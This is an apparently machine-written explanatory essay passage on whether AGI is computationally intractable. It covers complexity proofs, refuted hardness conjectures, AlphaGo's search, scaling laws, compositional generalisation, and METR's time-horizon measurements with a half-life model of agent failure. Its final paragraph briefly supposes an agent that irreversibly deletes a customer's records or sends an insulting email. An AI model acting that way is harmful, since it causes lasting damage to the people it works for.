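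The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n, the size of the situation. If n is 100 and the power is three, beating chance by one in a million is enough. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success is above a similar limit. Making the task this easy strengthens the theorem, because if even this is intractable, matching a person must be too.

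Van Rooij and colleagues prove their Ingenia theorem by reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample in this problem is a string of n bits with a one-bit label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work on the NP-hardness of learning programs implies that no efficient method can do this, under standard assumptions.

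Suppose someone had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning. They could give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem and test the program it returned on fresh samples. The learner would eventually return a program that beat chance if a perfect program existed, and would never do so otherwise. It would therefore solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such learner can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the short run are at best decoys. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported this as a prediction that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI by machine learning.

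### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto thinks the proof uses D in two different senses. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), he points out that the informal account treats D as the distribution of situations and human behaviour, but the proof requires a learner that works for any distribution.

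If D can be anything, the theorem means only that no efficient learner can learn every function from examples, which Leslie Valiant had established by 1984. If D describes human behaviour, the reduction fails when the learner is given a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A learner may do well on human behaviour but fail on these artificial samples, in which case it solves no intractable problem.

Human data are also highly structured. Natural images have parts within parts, and chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. A defender of the proof might reply that human behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary, but would have to prove this, which requires a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues define the term only informally.

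Guerzhoy also replaces "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every mathematical step stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But a neural network had learned to do it well by 2012.

Guerzhoy also points to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best on all problems, but a method can suit a particular kind of data well. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which seems to make natural images easier to learn. A proof that AGI is intractable would probably have to rule out every learning method whose bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a good enough inductive bias for AGI, but no one has proved that they can't.

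Someone might try to repair the proof by using only the hardest part of human behaviour, since people can follow algorithms and some algorithms are practically impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and usually write down intermediate steps, which may make learning easier if the data include them. People may also mostly follow known algorithms, whose code a learner could find in its training data. Neither a learner nor a human employee could predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, a random key used once.

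The objection defeats the claim that AGI has been proved intractable. The theorem does rule out an efficient learner that works on every distribution, so any system that learns human skills must exploit some structure in them. It doesn't show whether human skills have enough structure, or how much data a learner needs to find it. Guerzhoy (2026) has since sorted sceptical arguments by whether the proposed obstacle is that the relevant tasks are uncomputable, that they are intractable, or that learning them takes infeasible amounts of data. An argument of the last kind could still be correct even if every proof of intractability fails.

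A repaired theorem would still not justify the forecast about computing power. Like NP-hardness, it would describe how the required computation grows as situations become ever larger, but the situations people handle have a limited size. A forecast would also have to be based on how much computation is needed at that size.

### The hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Proofs that AGI is computationally out of reach depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Theorists often also use more precise conjectures, several of which were disproved in late 2026.

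The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis covered all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network. Textbook methods take about n³ steps for a network of n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

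In practice, the reduction in steps is negligible. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent cuts the steps by about 1%, and halving them would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For a network of a million points, the reduction is about 0.7%. These figures leave out constant factors, so if the new 3SUM method needed even 2% more work per step, it would be slower than the textbook method on a million numbers.

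The result matters more as evidence about hardness conjectures. Many researchers had trusted these conjectures because decades of attempts to find faster methods had failed. Yet *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) soon gave a different algorithm for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain and uses fairly simple counting and hashing. If specialists missed such a short solution for so long, their failure to find a fast method for some other problem is weaker evidence that none exists.

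The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was disproved in the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule involves at most three switches, and one might require, for example, that switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero.

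OpenAI and then Anthropic released refutations in October. Their algorithms count the settings that obey every rule in about 2 to the power n/f steps, where f grows without limit but extremely slowly. Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version with a small example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. Three switches must obey two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Both rules involve switch 2, so counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying gives the wrong total. The algorithm gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3, using a dial T that runs from 0 to 1. The total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules share no switch, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the slope of −2 back to T = 0 gives the answer, five settings.

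Genewein and colleagues called these results candidate refutations, and they have since held up. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then published a separate, elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

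OpenAI's algorithm won't solve any real puzzle faster. Szeider calculated that the sharper of its two versions still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes anything that could fit in a computer's memory. Dias and Lima found that, for puzzles with at most a few clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

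Most of the wider theory of hard problems also still holds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on ETH remain true, with slightly smaller exponents, under a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict. The new running times are also far above polynomial, so they do not affect P ≠ NP or the Ingenia theorem.

The refutation doesn't help solve the travelling salesman problem either. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to be useful. The best exact methods for arbitrary distances still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, as they did when researchers found the near-perfect tour of 1,904,711 cities.

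## Checking whether learned systems pay the exponential cost

Specialists devised the shortcuts behind that tour, but a general intelligence would have to find most of its own, so it matters how much training that takes. The board game Go is a good first case because it has an enormous number of possibilities and researchers have published detailed accounts of how they trained systems to play it.

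### How learning shrinks the search in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. That makes 250¹⁵⁰ sequences of moves, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. The alpha–beta search that beat the world chess champion had not worked in Go, where nobody could write a good formula for judging a position.

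Their program, AlphaGo, reduced both the 250 and the 150. To reduce the 250, DeepMind trained a policy network, a neural network that gives every legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions played by experts on an online server, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. A search can then concentrate on the few moves with high probabilities. In a second round of training, the network played earlier versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. Without any look-ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

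To reduce the search depth of 150 moves, the researchers trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The search can then stop after a few moves instead of playing to the end. They first trained the network on whole games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, and the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from the position with the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

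Suppose five moves per turn are worth considering and the value network is reliable after ten turns. The search must then examine 5¹⁰ lines, or about 10 million. AlphaGo's actual search is more flexible. In each simulation, it adds a bonus to each move's average value so far and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network rates as more probable, and it shrinks with every visit, so the search can return to a less-visited move when the average values of the others fall. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, but from a much smaller base, and the search no longer has to reach the end of the game. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match.

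The next version learned without human games. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single network provides both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, and it begins with random play. The training repeats four steps:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network.
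2. The search usually settles on better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the result of the search, and its estimate closer to the game's actual winner.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves again.

This trains the network to produce directly what the program previously had to find by search. The program, named AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games in three days. At about 150 moves per game, that is roughly 10¹² simulations, which is a lot of computation but a negligible fraction of 10³⁶⁰. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

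A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 3,055 without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion needed search on 176 graphics chips to reach 3,144. With search, the new program reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games, so learning had made search far more productive but not unnecessary.

The same method worked in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

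These counts overstate the saving, because a neural network needs far more computation per position than a handwritten formula. AlphaZero's training also used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, separate the resources developers use once to build a system from those users need each time they apply it. As the number of uses rises, the average resources per use approach the second amount. Training on Go takes a lot of computation, but every later game benefits from it. There is no such saving for a problem that arises only once and resembles no other.

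A learned shortcut can also fail in situations that were rare in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman program descended from these methods. The opponent played Go badly, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. KataGo plays superbly in the positions that normal games produce, which is much easier than playing well in every possible position.

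### Protein structures and the Riemann hypothesis

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Yet real proteins often fold in less than a second, so folding evidently doesn't involve a search through every shape.

For decades, researchers tried to calculate protein shapes from physics. *Starting at Go* recounts that around 2010 they began using clues from biology. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together as the protein evolves, even when they are far apart along the chain. Researchers can therefore compare many related proteins to infer which parts probably touch. The known shapes of similar proteins give further clues, and machine learning made it possible to use all of this information much more efficiently.

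In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of prediction methods, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on evolutionary clues from related proteins, which are in effect the results of experiments evolution has already run. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

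Lighthill's own example of a hopeless search was automatic theorem proving. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. If each line had offered only two choices, the number of possible texts would have more than five million digits.

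Several things narrowed the search. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, and Alpöge tried to adapt one of those proofs. He steered the work towards a promising analogy, and Claude, which had learned from much of existing mathematics, supplied many of the decisive steps. Lean can also reject an invalid step immediately, so later steps need not depend on an error. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

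One proof is enough to show that the number of possible proofs is a poor guide to whether a search will succeed. It can't show how the work grows from easy theorems to hard ones, or how many other conjectures the same approach would prove.

These cases support the remark by Genewein and colleagues that gains come from more efficient search. The researchers also mention simplified models, which leave fewer dimensions to search, and note that a large enough model can store solutions after computing them once, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. More computation still helps, but how much depends on how well the search is guided.

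### What the theory promises

An arbitrary smooth function of ten inputs takes about 10¹⁰ examples to learn to within 0.1. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) studied functions with more structure in *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. Suppose the ten inputs combine two at a time, like players in a knockout tournament, so that nine small functions of two inputs produce the final answer. For an error ε and n inputs, the number of units a network needs is, leaving out constant factors,

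shallow network: (1/ε)ⁿ

deep network with the same tree structure: (n − 1) × (1/ε)²

With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives 10¹⁰ and the second gives 900. Adding an eleventh input multiplies the first result by ten and adds 100 to the second. A deep network avoids the exponential growth because it can approximate each small function separately, and each has at most two inputs.

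That result concerns the size of the network. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber (2020) proved a similar result for the amount of training data. As examples accumulate, the error falls at a rate that depends on how many inputs the hardest part of the function has and how smooth that part is, not on the total number of inputs. The proof assumes that training finds a network that fits the examples about as well as possible.

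Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that everything a computer can calculate efficiently is built from small parts. This is because engineers can turn any fast program into a circuit of gates with two inputs each.

This does not fully answer the combinatorial argument, because the theory guarantees that a compact network exists but leaves open whether training can find it. Encryption, for example, is also a fast program made of small parts, so a compact network exists for it, but nobody knows how to learn a good cipher from examples of its inputs and outputs. Van Rooij and colleagues raised the same difficulty about finding a network through training.

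A second line of theory starts from the data. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but they don't vary independently, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and objects have regular shapes. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated that it is between 26 and 43 for ImageNet photographs (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, 2021).

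Sharma and Kaplan (2020) connected this number to the size of the network in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Their argument has three steps:

1. A network with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional surface into about N patches, each with a width of about N^(−1/d).
2. If the network treats the function as flat or evenly sloping within each patch, its mistake grows with the square of the width, so it is about N^(−2/d).
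3. The usual measures of error square the mistake again, which gives N^(−4/d).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. That is 4 times as many at d = 8 and 1,024 times as many at d = 40. For photographs, the multiplier would be between about 90 and 1,700. If all 150,528 numbers in a photograph varied independently, the multiplier would have more than 11,000 digits.

For a given kind of data, then, the number of parameters needed to reach a given error follows a power law, and bigger networks bring steady gains. But that number still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. For a halving of the error, b in the budget formula is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Computation rises faster than the number of parameters, because larger networks train on more data. If the amount of data grows in proportion to N, the 1,024-fold increase in parameters at d = 40 becomes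 about a millionfold increase in computation. A sceptic could reasonably argue that general tasks have a high intrinsic dimension, and that the combinatorial explosion therefore reappears in them.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the intrinsic dimension of language. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Under Sharma and Kaplan's formula, this implies an intrinsic dimension of about 53, and halving the error would take about 9,000 times the parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated an exponent of 0.34, which implies about 12 dimensions and only 8 times the parameters. One reason for the gap is that the later fit separates out the error due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove.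 A scaling exponent is therefore hard to interpret as evidence for or against the combinatorial claim unless it is clear whether the error it describes includes this unpredictability.

### New combinations of familiar skills

Average error also says little about which tasks a model can do, or whether it can combine skills in ways it has never practised.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills. A model that fails at most combinations of skills therefore can't have a low average error, because the text is made up of those combinations. They calculate that when the avoidable part of the error halves, a model handles combinations of 2k skills as well as it previously handled combinations of k. Under the scaling laws of the time, halving the error this way takes roughly a tenfold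 increase in scale.

A hundredfold increase would therefore take a model from combining pairs of skills to combining groups of eight. With 1,000 skills, the number of possible combinations rises from 499,500 to about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, a factor of nearly 50 trillion. If the theory is right, the scale a model needs follows a power law in the number of skills combined. This conclusion assumes that skills mix at random, which is only approximately true of real text, since some skills, such as knitting and contract law, rarely appear together.

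Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and particular forms of logical argument, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each request, k skills and one topic are picked at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. For k = 5 there are about 7.9 billion possible requests, so a model can't have seen most of them. GPT-4 and another model graded the answers, and people checked some of the grades.

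Most models in the test stopped doing well once they had to combine two or three skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and the researchers estimated that it succeeded often enough that it must have been producing combinations absent from its training text. However, skills are easy to combine in a short artificial passage, and a model may grade leniently.

A follow-up gives stronger evidence that models can learn to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four and five skills, and also improved on skills left out of the training texts.

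Controlled experiments with images have been less encouraging. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained networks on some pairings of visual concepts and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the unseen pairings. Greater variety in the training data helped even when the dataset stayed the same size. If a network represents an image as the sum of one component for each concept, two pairings per concept value are enough for it to handle the rest. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, that means about 200 pairings out of 10,000.

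*Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations as data and model size grew, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possibilities. The paper also proves that the number of neurons needed grows only linearly with the number of parts.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since both found that the range of examples matters a lot. Earlier work on language also gave mixed results. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reviews tests in which various networks did not show that they reliably recombine what they know, and studies suggesting that some memorise long stretches of sentences instead. Compositional generalisation seems to be a matter of degree, and more data of the same kind may not improve it.

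### Rare concepts and the need for data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) produced some of the best evidence for the sceptics in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models trained on such data. Performance rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. If a tenfold increase adds ten points, going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times as many examples. The models did especially badly on a new test of 290 rare concepts.

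The data needed here grows exponentially with the accuracy a developer wants, but this doesn't show that it grows exponentially with the number of things a task combines. The growth still matters for AGI because skilled work includes many rare cases, and for some of them 1,000 times as many examples may not exist.

Combinations could make this much worse. If two objects each appear in one image in 100,000, and do so independently, they appear together in one in 10 billion. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, needs to see such objects together in training. For images whose combination of objects never appeared in the training data, CLIP's performance could be predicted accurately from how common each individual object was in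 that data. CLIP therefore needs a lot of data for each object, but apparently not for each combination, at least when it only has to recognise which objects are present.

Developers can also collect or generate more examples of a rare concept, and a system that can look things up may not need to have learned the concept in advance. Neither remedy helps if nobody has noticed that the concept is missing.

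### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Other critics found that models failed when they had to carry out several steps that depended on earlier ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a small planning problem. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but pairs of four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Models trained on many worked problems did almost perfectly on problem sizes they had seen but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure.

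A system that works this way does face a combinatorial explosion. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many for any training set to cover. The school method can multiply any of these pairs with only 400 single-digit multiplications and some additions. So the result shows what happens when a system doesn't learn the structure of a task in training. The next question is whether better training would teach it that structure.

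In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a model to write out every intermediate step of a multiplication, then removed the steps a few at a time. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps down. But people chose the steps and the order in which to remove them, so this doesn't show that a model would have found the method unaided.

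In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism of models that reason at length before answering. They tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the instructions made little difference.

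Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the test itself. A tower of 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, the answer would take about 160,000 tokens, and the models had at most 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it.

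This reply is only partly right. Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles that were solvable, but they still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fit comfortably within the limit, so the limit does not explain the failure.

It was, however, a failure to carry out a known procedure, not a failure of search. A short rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so no search is needed. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, and a person with a pencil would also have to write out every move. The puzzle mainly tests whether a model can avoid errors over a long task. Better organisation can reduce these errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave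 each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a fresh copy of a model, had several copies vote, and got all 1,048,575 moves right.

The models that failed in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and current models are much stronger. An AI agent that can run code can write a short program to multiply long numbers or list the moves of a puzzle, instead of working through every step itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also combines far more dependent steps than any of these tests, though with Lean to check them. Learned systems can clearly put many steps together, but it is less clear how reliably they do so when no program catches their mistakes.

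### Signs that a task has structure

Some tasks really do require exhaustive search, and a few questions help to identify them.

| Question | Answer for a structured task | Answer for an exhaustive one |
|---|---|---|
| Does a nearly correct attempt do better than a random one? | Usually, as in Go | No, as with an encryption key |
| Are good solutions common? | Yes, or at least near one another | Only one, in no predictable place |
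| Does practice on some combinations help with others? | Yes, so tests on unseen combinations go well | No, each has to be learned separately |
| What happens to the cost as the task grows? | Each doubling of size multiplies it by a fixed factor | Each added unit multiplies it by a fixed factor |
| Do people get better at it with practice? | Yes | No, beyond working faster |

The last question is especially useful for judging AGI. A person who considered one option every second for fifty years, without sleeping, would get through about 1.6 billion, fewer than the number of joint settings of 31 on-off switches. If people do well at a task with more possibilities than this, the task must have structure that a brain can use. Evolution and earlier generations may have found much of that structure, so we can't infer from human performance how much training a machine would need to find it. The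 argument is weaker still for ASI, since there may be no human performance to point to.

How well a method performs also depends on who chooses the cases. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Quicksort, which sorts nearly all lists quickly but is very slow on a few. An attacker can overload a server by sending it those few. Another sorting method, Timsort, gains speed because most real lists are already partly in order. The defeat of KataGo shows that an opponent can seek out a learned system's worst cases too.

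The most direct test is to measure how the required resources grow with problem size, but this takes several sizes and a method that has had a fair chance to improve. In 2023, results on multiplication seemed to show exponential growth, but a year later a much smaller model trained in a different way no longer showed it at nine digits. Steep growth may therefore be due to the method tested rather than the task. Slow growth is more informative, because a single method that handles increasingly large cases shows that exhaustive search is unnecessary over that range.

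## Measuring how failures and costs grow with task length

The most detailed measurements of how AI performance changes with task size come from software engineering, where researchers measure size by length. A longer task gives an AI agent more chances to make a mistake it never fixes. If those chances compound, the cost of getting a correct result could grow exponentially with length, even for a learned system that never searches through possible sequences of actions.

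### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not how long the model takes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR produced the estimates it published up to May 2026:

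1. METR designed 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each AI model attempted the tasks without help, usually several times.
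4. METR fitted a curve to each model's results and read off the length at which the chance of success was 50%.

If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α measures the model's ability and β sets how steeply success falls with length. METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates, and the slope of the trend gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so the exponential growth it finds was not assumed in the fits.

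The method works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and found that it mostly is, except that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide. They cite a METR study of video understanding and another team's study of a broad range of office work, both of which found that human time predicted AI success poorly.

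METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. The models failed so few tasks that small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimated time horizons noticeably. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

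METR therefore built a harder set of tasks and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human completion times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the models did worse on a few added tasks that call for judgment.

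### How far the trend depends on the human times

Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend without treating the human times as exact. METR's usual method ignores failed human attempts, the uncertainty in averaging only a few people's times, and the guesswork in estimating times for tasks that nobody completed. Accounting for these factors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

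The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current doubling rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of this size would hardly change the overall picture.

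ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR estimated, and the doubling time could be wrong too. Forecasts also depend on the choice of model, since Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

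A more serious doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. For the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's records and 41 times the figure from Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at the benchmark's pace. But Naam also finds that the task lengths from the internal records are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, in which case the gap will take longer to close.

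### The half-life model and the cost of retrying

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Perhaps an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its success rate would then have a half-life, which is the time horizon h. For a task of length T,

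success = 2^(−T/h)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human working time that a task requires. It completes half of 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks.

Someone who needs a correct result can rerun the agent until it succeeds. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of success, or 2^(T/h). For a 160-hour task (four working weeks), that is 2^(160/27), or about 61 attempts. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 181 attempts.

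The number of attempts grows exponentially with task length, multiplying by about 2.8 for each working week added. A model of how real agents fail therefore gives some support to the sceptics' second premise. The growth comes from accumulating errors, so it occurs even if the agent doesn't search through every possibility.

But the multiplier depends on the horizon h, which is growing. If h doubled every 3.6 months for a year, it would rise about tenfold, to 272 hours. The 160-hour task would then take 1.5 attempts on average, and an extra week of work would multiply the number of attempts by only 1.1. In the budget formula from the first section, this means that b, the factor by which each added unit multiplies the cost, would fall.

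Lengthening an agent's horizon increases the length of task it can complete much faster than paying for more attempts does. Someone willing to pay for 61 attempts can manage a 160-hour task today and, if the trend held, could manage one of about 1,600 hours a year later. Paying for ten times as many attempts with today's agent would add only 90 hours. Under the half-life model, almost all progress on long tasks therefore has to come from agents that make fewer uncorrected mistakes.

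### What the retry calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Suppose an automatic check always accepts correct work and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If only one attempt in 61 is correct, about three-quarters of the accepted results are wrong, because failures far outnumber successes. If two attempts in three are correct, only about 2% of the accepted results are wrong. A weak agent therefore needs a much better check for retrying to work. Without any check, retrying is useless because nobody would know when to stop.

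It also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer can throw away a bad draft, but an agent that has deleted a customer's records or sent an insulting email can't start again from the same position.

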